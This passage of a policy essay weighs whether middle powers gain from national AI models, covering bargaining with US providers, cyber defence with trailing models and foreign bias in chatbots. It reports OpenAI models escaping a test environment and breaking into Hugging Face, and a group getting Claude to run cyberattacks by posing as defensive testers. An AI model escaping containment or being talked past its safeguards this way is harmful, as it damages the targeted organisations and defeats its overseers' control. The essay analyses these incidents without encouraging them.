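A country can also gain leverage by making a breakdown more damaging to the other side. Leicht recommends that middle powers do this, rather than build domestic models, by holding bottlenecks, meaning sectors that stand between AI progress and its real-world effects. His examples include Dutch and Taiwanese positions in chip production, Korean and Japanese robotics, and German manufacturing. He reasons that if AI multiplies the output of factories and armies, the United States gains more from it in its competition with China when its allies have factories for AI to improve.

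In the example, suppose the country has no domestic model but a stalemate costs the American side 40. The price falls to 40, as it did with a domestic model worth 40. But the joint gain is now 120 instead of 40, so a deal could still go ahead despite a much larger security objection. This is an advantage of Leicht's approach, provided the people who would bear the cost can influence the decision.

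The events of June 2026 are evidence that they may not be able to. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht himself describes the allies as collateral damage of a domestic American dispute and says that no "rational economic incentive truly binds" the administration. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds that a chokepoint gives a country leverage only if it can endure American retaliation in that sector and others. A government that relies on American intelligence or weapons could easily lose more than it gains by withholding chip-making equipment.

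Tom Davidson, by contrast, argues in an essay for the research organisation Forethought that if the United States refused a middle power access, the only credible alternative would be to side with China. Under his proposal, middle powers would warn Washington that they would sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States if it denied them the AI they need for national security. He admits that this is far outside what governments would currently consider. Like Leicht, he advises against building frontier models, because catching up looks very hard.

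A country doesn't have to change sides to download a Chinese open-weight model, so the threat Davidson describes gets its force mainly from the damage that changing sides would do to the United States. This makes it powerful but hard to believe. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and European countries depend on American support in NATO, so changing sides could harm them more than losing a frontier model. The threat becomes more credible if access to the best AI is essential for defence, which is the case Davidson has in mind. Even then, changing sides would leave the country dependent on a different foreign government.

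A domestic model doesn't rule out either approach, but it can hinder them. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that a government with its own AI programme may put off access deals because it thinks the problem is under control. Chatham House's option of full alignment carries the opposite risk of committing too early. A country that commits to one superpower before it has written guarantees gives up its alternatives and has little left to bargain with.

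### AI access deals so far

The deals of 2025 and 2026 are poor evidence for any theory of bargaining, because few of them included guaranteed access to models. In a June 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that such guarantees were not yet part of any framework. The United Arab Emirates had to work hard just to persuade the US government to allow chip exports, so it couldn't ask for much more. The Norwegian data centre project Stargate began before countries were worried about access, and OpenAI later withdrew from part of it, leaving Microsoft to continue.

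Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States came closest to a broad agreement. In December 2025, Leicht says, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI then backed out of its Stargate commitment in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A British model would not have helped with the food dispute, which had nothing to do with AI. The model might have made OpenAI's departure slightly less painful, but OpenAI left over the cost and conditions of building a data centre.

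Leicht therefore prefers deals with developers. A country would offer about a gigawatt of data centre capacity within one to two years, and in return the developer would promise to make any model it offers on the American market available in that country too. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington for an exemption. Leicht concedes that such a promise would not have helped in June, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from American customers too. The promise would only protect a country from being treated worse than the American market.

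For access to the most restricted models, being trusted seems to matter more than having an alternative. Europe has Mistral, yet the European Union's cybersecurity agency still had to wait months for Mythos. Washington reportedly cleared Mythos for some Japanese banks before Japan had a national model. The interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, which the administration alleged had ties to China. If that is right, helping to build South Korea's national model did not protect SK Telecom. Leicht thinks access to these models will require shared security standards, including checks on companies' links to China.

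We cannot tell from these cases what would have happened without Mistral or with a Japanese model. The prices in private contracts would be the most useful evidence, but they are mostly secret. The clearest sign that a large customer values an alternative comes from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reports that ASML led a $2 billion funding round for Mistral in September 2025 and agreed to use Mistral's AI in its products and research. Whether ASML pays less for American models as a result is not public.

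### HIV medicines in Brazil

Brazil's negotiations over HIV medicines are a better test of whether domestic production can lower a foreign supplier's price. A 1996 law guaranteed patients free treatment, and Farmanguinhos, a state laboratory, made cheap copies of older drugs that were not patented in Brazil. For newer drugs, the government threatened to issue compulsory licences, which allow others to make a patented product without the owner's consent. In 2001 Merck cut its price for efavirenz by more than half, and Roche cut its price for nelfinavir by about 40 percent.

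Domestic production was one of several causes. The Indian company Cipla had offered a combination of HIV drugs for about $350 a year in February 2001, and campaigners around the world were pressing drug companies to lower their prices. But Farmanguinhos made the threat more credible, and its chemists could estimate what the drugs cost to make, so the ministry knew how far the companies could lower their prices.

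In 2007 Brazil rejected Merck's offer of a 30 percent price cut on efavirenz, carried out its threat to issue a compulsory licence, and bought generic versions from India. Imports let Brazil act on the threat at once, whereas the domestic producer, Farmanguinhos, did not deliver its own version until 2009. Open-weight models are the AI equivalent of the Indian generics, and a country can download them the same day.

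Brazil also bargained under far more favourable conditions than a country negotiating over AI would. The companies wanted revenue, and the dispute was about price. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, and Merck's drug did not improve every few months as AI models do, so the copy never fell behind. The United States had no security reason to keep the medicines out of Brazil, although it did challenge Brazil's patent law at the World Trade Organization before withdrawing the complaint in June 2001.

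### Terms worth asking for

A domestic model is most likely to improve terms for work it can already do well. If a tax office can switch to a domestic model at short notice to draft its routine letters, the foreign provider has to compete for that work, and the office can ask for a discount. The office should keep separate contracts for routine and difficult tasks, because in a single contract the provider can use the tasks that only the frontier model can do to defend its price for the rest.

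Data terms may be easier to win than large discounts. A government can ask the provider to process its data within the country, delete it after use and never train on it. The provider gives up something by agreeing, but probably much less than a ministry handling medical records gains. The demand is credible because the ministry can keep those records on the domestic model until the provider agrees. A stored open-weight model would work equally well as a fallback.

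The most useful continuity clauses address the first two of Leicht's levels of risk, price increases and throttled supply. A contract can cap yearly price rises, reserve a minimum amount of computing time, and require the provider to give a year's notice before retiring a model and to help move the work to a competitor. Throttling is the hardest to police because a provider can blame a shortage of chips, so Leicht also recommends buying from providers whose data centres are in different countries. A contract can require the provider to pay compensation for a complete cutoff, the third level, but it cannot make the provider disobey its own government.

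A national model one or two years behind the frontier is unlikely to win a country access to a system like Mythos, since Washington restricts such systems because of abilities that the older model can't replace. Leicht also told 80,000 Hours that a national model close enough to compete could make things worse. If middle powers published open models only four months behind the frontier, American companies would have four months to earn money from each new system, and Washington would have four months to prepare defences before anyone could download a model with the same dangerous abilities. A model that lags by a year or more is less likely to provoke a reaction from either, but it also gives American companies less reason to lower their prices.

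## Defending against cyberattacks with an older model

Success in cyber defence depends overall on how a defender's capabilities compare with an attacker's, but much of a security team's daily work only has to meet a fixed standard. A government that cannot get the newest American cyber models can use an older national model to help with that work. The older model is much less useful for finding flaws in the country's software before a better-equipped attacker does.

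### Work that tolerates an older model

Computers on a network keep logs of who signed in, which programs ran and what they connected to. Monitoring software raises alerts about suspicious entries, but most alerts turn out to be harmless. A model can triage them by reading each alert alongside the surrounding log entries and passing the unusual ones to a person. Woodward and Rogoyski list log triage among the tasks that do not need a frontier model, along with writing detection rules, reviewing code and deciding which patches (updates that fix flaws in software) to install first. Checking configurations probably does not need one either, since it means comparing each machine's settings with settings known to be safe.

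Security tools that are now at least two years old have already proved useful. Woodward and Rogoyski cite IBM's 2024 study of data breaches, in which organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per incident on average. Some of that saving may be due to good management, if well-run organisations both buy more AI and lose less money in a breach.

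The 2017 theft of records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax shows how much damage a failure at routine work can do. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), Equifax learned of the software flaw in March and began patching at once, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May, and the company took another 76 days to notice. Equifax relied on employees to know which software each system ran. A model from 2025 could help compile a list of that software, although ordinary inventory software could have done so in 2017.

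Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed in March 2026 that attacks run by AI tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If newer models get better at imitating ordinary users, an older model analyzing logs will miss more of their activity, and the success of log analysis will depend more on how the defender's model compares with the attacker's.

### Finding flaws before an attacker does

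An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Murphy and Stone summarise work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who showed that extra investment by both sides tends to favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. When both sides invest little, they rarely find the same flaw, so most of the flaws the attacker finds can still be exploited. With enough investment, the defender can find nearly all of a program's flaws, because their number is limited.

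Suppose a program has ten flaws and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. If the defender has fixed none, the attacker is almost certain to find a way in. If the defender had a 50 percent chance of fixing each flaw, independently of the attacker's search, the attacker still has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that remains. A model that finds only half of the flaws therefore gives much less than half of the protection. The attacker's chance falls to 40 percent if the defender's chance of fixing each flaw is 90 percent, and to 5 percent if it is 99 percent.

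Even a small difference in model age can matter for this work. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its programme for defenders, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, and Anthropic has an interest in making its newer model look better, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by effort alone.

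### Measured lags in cybersecurity

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models in cybersecurity. It gives results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The larger of AISI's tests has 70 tasks, each covering a single skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technically trained person with little security experience, and eight usually require an expert with more than ten years of it. The other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

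AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long sequence of steps without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

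AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and nobody defends the simulated networks. It did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The comparison also stops at the February 2026 frontier, and AISI warns that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

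By late July, Kimi K3 had not repeated them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed the model jointly with AISI before Moonshot released its weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get towards a working attack on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser once it knows the flaw. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target, the most severe outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

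Kimi K3 also completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole range once in ten attempts, so a model that anyone can now download can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network on its own. CAISI calls the assessment preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do.

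The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weaker in cybersecurity than on general tests because of distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attack work, so a model trained on those outputs would have seen little of it. If this explanation is right, any national model that learns from the leading models' public answers will have the same weakness. Neither assessment included a national model, so such a model could be further behind in cybersecurity than it is in general.

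A December test suggests that a model a few months newer can succeed at an attack where an older one fails. AISI built a hardened network called Zero Energy, without planting any route for the attacker, and asked models to take over its research section. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical run with the newest model took about 15 hours and cost about $168. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration mistake by AISI gave the models a better starting position than intended. But all three models took the same test, so these shortcomings do not explain why only GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

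### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public library of models and data, and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to triage alerts, detected the intruder. Investigators then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions.

The investigators first sent the records to commercial frontier models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and, within hours, completed work that would usually take days. None of the attacker's data or the passwords it referred to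 left the company.

OpenAI announced the following week that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The defenders had therefore used a weaker model to trace an attack by stronger ones. For this job, being able to run the model without someone else's restrictions mattered more than how capable it was.

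That is a good reason to keep a model at home, but it doesn't have to be a national one. GLM-5.2 was a Chinese model that could be downloaded for free, and in AISI's tests it was only months behind the frontier. The incident is not evidence that a model one or two years behind could have done the same analysis. GLM-5.2 also helped only after the break-in, and Hugging Face already had the chips and engineers to run it.

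Sherman points out that an American ban on Chinese models would have left the company without its best tool. A government that bars Chinese models from its networks should prepare a substitute, such as a Mistral model or one of the government's own. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident.

### Counting the months of exposure

The effect of a lag on the search for flaws can be put into a simple formula. Start counting in the month when a frontier model first becomes able to find a certain class of flaws. Then

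exposure = months until defenders have the capability + months to patch − months until attackers have it.

A negative result means no exposure. Suppose attackers get the capability from an open-weight release in month 5, which is within AISI's range, and defenders need two months to patch. A national model 12 months behind the frontier then leaves the country exposed for 12 + 2 − 5 = 9 months. The table's last two columns each change one assumption.

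| What the defenders use | Month they get the capability | Exposure with attackers at month 5 and two months to patch | If attackers have it from the start | If patching takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to the frontier model | 0 | None | 2 months | 1 month |
| The same open weights as the attackers | 5 | 2 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| A national model 12 months behind | 12 | 9 months | 14 months | 13 months |
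| A national model 24 months behind | 24 | 21 months | 26 months | 25 months |

If attackers and defenders rely on the same open-weight model, defenders are exposed for as long as patching takes, regardless of when the model is released. In this example, a country that can run that model gains nothing from a weaker national one.

Well-resourced attackers may not have to wait for open weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that had got Claude to carry out cyberattacks by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and the group broke into a few of them. Even with early access, the country would be exposed to such attackers while it patches.

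Kimi K3's results suggest, however, that open models may take longer to catch up on the hardest work. If an open release with that capability comes only in month 10, the model 12 months behind leaves 4 months of exposure, the model 24 months behind leaves 16, and the open weights leave 2. The delay therefore helps a trailing model a lot, but doesn't make it better than the free open weights.

### How far the example holds

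The example assumes that a defender needs a model as capable as the attacker's. Defenders often have an advantage, because they can read the source code of their own programs, while an attacker may see only how a program behaves from outside. A ministry with the source code of its tax system might find flaws with an older model that an outsider would struggle to find with a newer one. Defenders do not have this advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

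The government usually doesn't have the source code for commercial software either, but the vendor does. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco all had early access to Mythos Preview, and their patches reach customers everywhere, including in countries without access to the model. A country's own model has almost no effect on how soon someone finds the flaws in these products. It can make more difference for software the country writes itself, such as benefits systems and population registers.

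Human experts can also make up for some of a model's weaknesses. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a widely used router system. Researchers directed the search and tested each finding on real equipment. On some tasks, good researchers could probably get more out of an older model than a novice could from a newer one. But attackers can employ experts too, and a country with few experts will depend more on having a better model.

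Using several tools helps if they find different flaws. Suppose an open-weight model finds 60 percent of the flaws in a program and a national model finds 40 percent. If their searches are independent, together they find 76 percent. If the national model finds only easy flaws that the open-weight model also finds, the total stays at 60 percent. A government could measure the overlap cheaply by running both models on old software with known flaws, and should do so before describing its national model as a second line of defence.

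Two months to patch is an optimistic assumption for many organisations. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. The 2017 WannaCry attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

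Murphy and Stone argue that many such organisations have escaped attack mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. AI makes each attack cheaper and helps attackers turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack more quickly. When a patch is released, they can therefore exploit the flaw before slow organisations install the patch. A hospital that still hasn't installed last spring's updates gains little from a ministry's model that finds new flaws.

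Patching is already the bottleneck for well-run projects. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow because most of the reports were recent, but a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. In October, a wave of critical disclosures called "Black October" strained emergency responders. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks their extra work looks like a sign that the system is working.

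An older model may be more useful for patching than for finding new flaws, because it can help write, test and install fixes for flaws that someone else has found. Companies used Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. In the example, each month saved on patching reduces exposure as much as cutting the model's lag by a month, and faster patching is probably cheaper for most governments.

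Basic security measures such as two-factor authentication, careful limits on who can reach which systems, and good logs can help prevent a break-in even while a flaw is unpatched. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI had so far exploited familiar weaknesses and did "not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound." AISI's December result weakens that claim, because the newest models took over Zero Energy, a hardened network. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he still told British organisations to reconsider their risk assessments.

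Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a trailing capability is "a floor, not parity". This fairly describes what a national model can do for triage, configuration and patching when the country has nothing better, but a stored open-weight model currently provides a higher floor.

### Terms of early access

Early access was the only option in the table that left no exposure in the basic case, so its terms matter more than a year's difference in the age of a national model. Anthropic launched its programme on 7 April 2026 with 11 outside partners, all of them American, and more than 40 further organisations that maintain critical software. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At first, partners had to keep their findings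 within the programme. In May the company began allowing them to share flaws with regulators, industry bodies and the public, according to Quartz (2026).

Foreign defenders generally got access later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, could join once they met its security requirements. A week later, two months after the launch, BT became the first British company to confirm its membership, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026). In the example, a two-month delay still leaves no exposure. ENISA got Mythos in September, after the American restrictions. Its delay of about five months is, in the example, no better than waiting for the open weights. In practice, its access was probably still worth having, because Kimi K3 had not matched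 the leading American models on the hardest work.

Since October, Anthropic has offered three levels of access, all of which include its latest Mythos models. The lowest, Defense Access, covers investigating incidents and analysing malicious software, which is roughly what Hugging Face needed. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days, so an organisation should apply before it is attacked. The next level, Red Team Access, adds simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems and can take weeks to approve.

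The difference between these levels is large. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports 50 trials in which Anthropic asked Opus 5.5 to carry out multistage cyber operations. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

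Anthropic reserves the highest level for organisations that test systems such as power grids, telecom networks and government administrative networks, and it reviews each applicant together with the US government. A foreign ministry that wants to test its most sensitive systems this way therefore needs US approval. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, so a foreign company may end up holding a list of the ministry's weaknesses. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control.

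OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, whose users include NATO, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland.

Losing access to the model would do less harm to cyber defence than to a service that needs the model every day, because patches stay in place after access ends. A country that uses three months of early access to fix its benefits system keeps those fixes through a shutdown like the one in June. The system becomes exposed again as programmers add new code and as newer models find flaws that the last search missed.

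## Foreign influence over what a country's AI tells its citizens

The argument that a national model would protect against foreign influence over information has four premises: citizens get political information from AI, foreign control shapes that information, citizens would use a domestic model instead, and the domestic model would be less biased.

### Four problems that people call bias

A foreign state or company may deliberately try to change what people believe, either by altering a model or by planting text for models to learn from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes Russia's Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to win readers.

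Built-in censorship happens when a developer trains its model to refuse or evade certain topics, usually because its own government requires it. A slant can also be unintended. If most of the text about a country praises its leaders, a model trained on that text will tend to praise them too. A model may also be bad at the national language. If it misunderstands a question in Kazakh about pensions, its answer will be wrong without favouring anyone.

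### Censorship in Chinese models

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the time, and the others less than 3 percent. DeepSeek refused about 36 percent, and about 22 percent of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weak technology is probably not the main cause. Where the model came from also mattered more than the language of the question.

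Few people in Germany or Thailand ask about Chinese dissidents, so questions about other countries are a more relevant test. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, put the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries to four Chinese models in April 2026. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi soon moved on to the Communist Party's foreign policy. On the ten most affected topics, the four models switched to official messaging in an average of 24 percent of answers in English and 59 percent in Mandarin.

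Chinese rules may explain why the censorship spreads this far. Before launch, a provider must show that its model handles at least 90 percent of a 2,000-question test acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within official positions. A provider can pass easily by training the model to react to words like "opposition", but the model then also reacts to them in questions about Estonia.

The result depends heavily on the model, however. Qwen 3.5 diverted about 14 percent of its answers on the ten topics in both languages, and GLM-5 diverted only 8 percent in English. The models answered questions about food, geography and education without trouble, except when the questions concerned Taiwan. The test also has weaknesses. Another AI model scored the answers, and each question was asked only once. The questions also went through a reseller whose suppliers may add their own instructions, so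 a downloaded copy might behave differently.

A country that downloads a model's weights avoids some of its censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) recorded cases in which DeepSeek's online service returned an error message instead of an answer, which suggests a filter outside the model. Other censorship is in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it. But *R1dacted* (2025) tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 prompts that test for censorship and found only 13 clear refusals, a count that would miss polite but evasive answers.

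Further training can remove many of the refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, and that the resulting models refuse less and still reason well. Others have edited out the parameters most closely linked to censorship. The paper still rejects the idea that the censorship is a "thin detachable mask" on a neutral model. Refusals are easy to count, but a retrained model that answers every question may still leave out awkward facts. A government that adapts a Chinese model should therefore test what the answers contain.

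### Slant in American models

Using an American model can still expose a country's citizens to Chinese state influence. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training dataset contained text from Chinese state-coordinated media, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. To test the effect of such text, they trained Meta's Llama 2 further on news scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time.

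The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the judges chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time, the rate expected by chance.

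The researchers then compared English with the main languages of 37 other countries. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its language tended to be towards its government. This is a correlation, but the pattern held when they repeated the audit on newer models. In countries with less press freedom, the American model is slanted towards the citizens' *own* government. A domestic developer that trained on more text in the national language would probably make that slant worse.

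*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) shows why small languages are especially exposed. State media supplied 0.19 percent of the English web pages in a 2025 training dataset, but 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages, 6.8 percent of the Khmer and 5.3 percent of the Kazakh in a similar multilingual dataset. Outlets under state editorial control produced most of those pages. In English, these outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The recent part of that rise happened because independent publishers have blocked the programs that collect web pages.

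Propaganda can also reach a model after training, through search results. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media articles on territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which are aimed at foreigners, had the strongest effect. A domestic model that searches the web would retrieve the same articles, so its builders would have to choose its sources carefully.

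American models also refuse some political requests. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, five of them American. The models refused 34 percent of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 percent of those about five freer countries. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Thailand's king but wrote all five against Donald Trump. The Board ran the tests from Australia, where Thai law does not apply. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so a user who wants the flyer can switch to another foreign model. A Thai national model might not help, since its developer would be subject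 to Thai law.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. How much this matters depends on how far a conversation can change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this with almost 7,000 people. In most of its experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

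The AI beat everyone, including world-champion debaters who had prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. It beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. It seems to have won by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

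Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If one in ten voters had such a conversation that long before an election, the average remaining shift across all voters would be about 0.2 points on the agreement scale. Regular conversations could have a larger effect, but this experiment did not test them.

These results also don't show that a foreign model could decide a national election. The researchers told the AI to argue for one side, whereas an ordinary assistant with a slant doesn't usually campaign. The participants were paid, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is a lot of attention from an undecided voter. They rated policies instead of voting, and no rival campaign responded.

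Experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues are closer to real elections because they measured support for candidates. Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, according to Smithsonian magazine, and voters in Canada and Poland moved about ten points on average. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects may not carry over to real politics. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a developer could use its model to influence voters, and they justify monitoring models before elections, but they don't show that any developer has done so.

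### Whether people would switch

A domestic assistant protects only the people who use it. If it took over 10 percent of a country's political conversations and removed all foreign slant from them, the other 90 percent would be unaffected. No public figures appear to compare weekly use of national assistants with that of ChatGPT and its rivals, so the third premise is largely untested. Several national models, such as India's specialised EKA-1, are not competing for the users of those assistants.

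A lag of one to two years does little direct harm to a model's answers about politics. Explaining how parliament passes a budget takes only a certain level of ability, which an older model with good sources can reach. The lag matters because most people choose an assistant for help with things like homework, spreadsheets and travel plans, and then ask the same assistant about the election. If the domestic assistant is noticeably worse at everyday tasks, they will probably be using a foreign one when they have a political question.

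The history of search engines suggests that a domestic product can compete with foreign ones if it serves local users better, but that patriotism alone isn't enough. South Korea's Naver competed successfully with Google for two decades, helped by a large collection of Korean questions and answers written by its users. In 2020 the French government decided to make Qwant, a French search engine, the default on civil servants' computers, yet Qwant has never won more than a small share of French searches. A national model that is clearly better in the national language might succeed as Naver did. There is still little evidence that national models have this advantage, since few tests compare them with the best foreign models in small languages.

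A government can also place its assistant in schools and on official websites, or block competing ones. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Blocking makes people use the domestic model but leaves them with no other model to check it against.

### Whether the domestic model would be less biased

A country that builds its own model replaces the political pressures on a foreign developer with domestic ones. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. A citizen may therefore get more candid answers about her own government from a foreign model. Chatham House warns that governments can use sovereign AI for repression and surveillance.

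Russia's experience with Yandex shows that a government can influence a domestic service it did not build, even when foreign governments cannot easily do so. Yandex was a private company whose search engine many Russians preferred to Google, and its home page listed the day's top news. From 2017, a law made large news aggregators responsible for the accuracy of stories unless they came from registered media outlets, so Yandex's list relied increasingly on outlets the state could control.

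A trailing model is good enough for this kind of propaganda. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people. Ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points of persuasion. Choosing the most persuasive of several possible replies at each turn raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. So a government's model could be too weak to attract users by itself but still quite capable of persuading those who have to use it.

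Many democracies have some experience with this problem because they fund broadcasters that ministers can't direct. A national model could have similar protection, with an independent board, published training data and a public record of changes to its instructions. But such independence can disappear quickly. State Media Monitor, the database behind Li and colleagues' work, reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to state-controlled in 2025. A government considering a national model should therefore consider how its least scrupulous successor could use the model.

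### Audits, disclosure, data and adapted models

The table compares what a domestic model, trained from scratch, can correct with what a cheaper remedy can do.

| Problem | What a domestic model corrects | Cheaper remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate manipulation | Removes the foreign developer, but not propaganda on the web | Repeated audits, which may miss rare or well-hidden manipulation |
| Built-in censorship | Removes foreign rules, though domestic ones may replace them | A foreign model with little censorship, or retrained open weights |
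| Unintended slant | Lets the builder choose the data, if good data exists | Better data for foreign developers, with audits to check the result |
| Poor national-language performance | May help, if the language has enough good text | National-language data for foreign developers, or adapted open weights |

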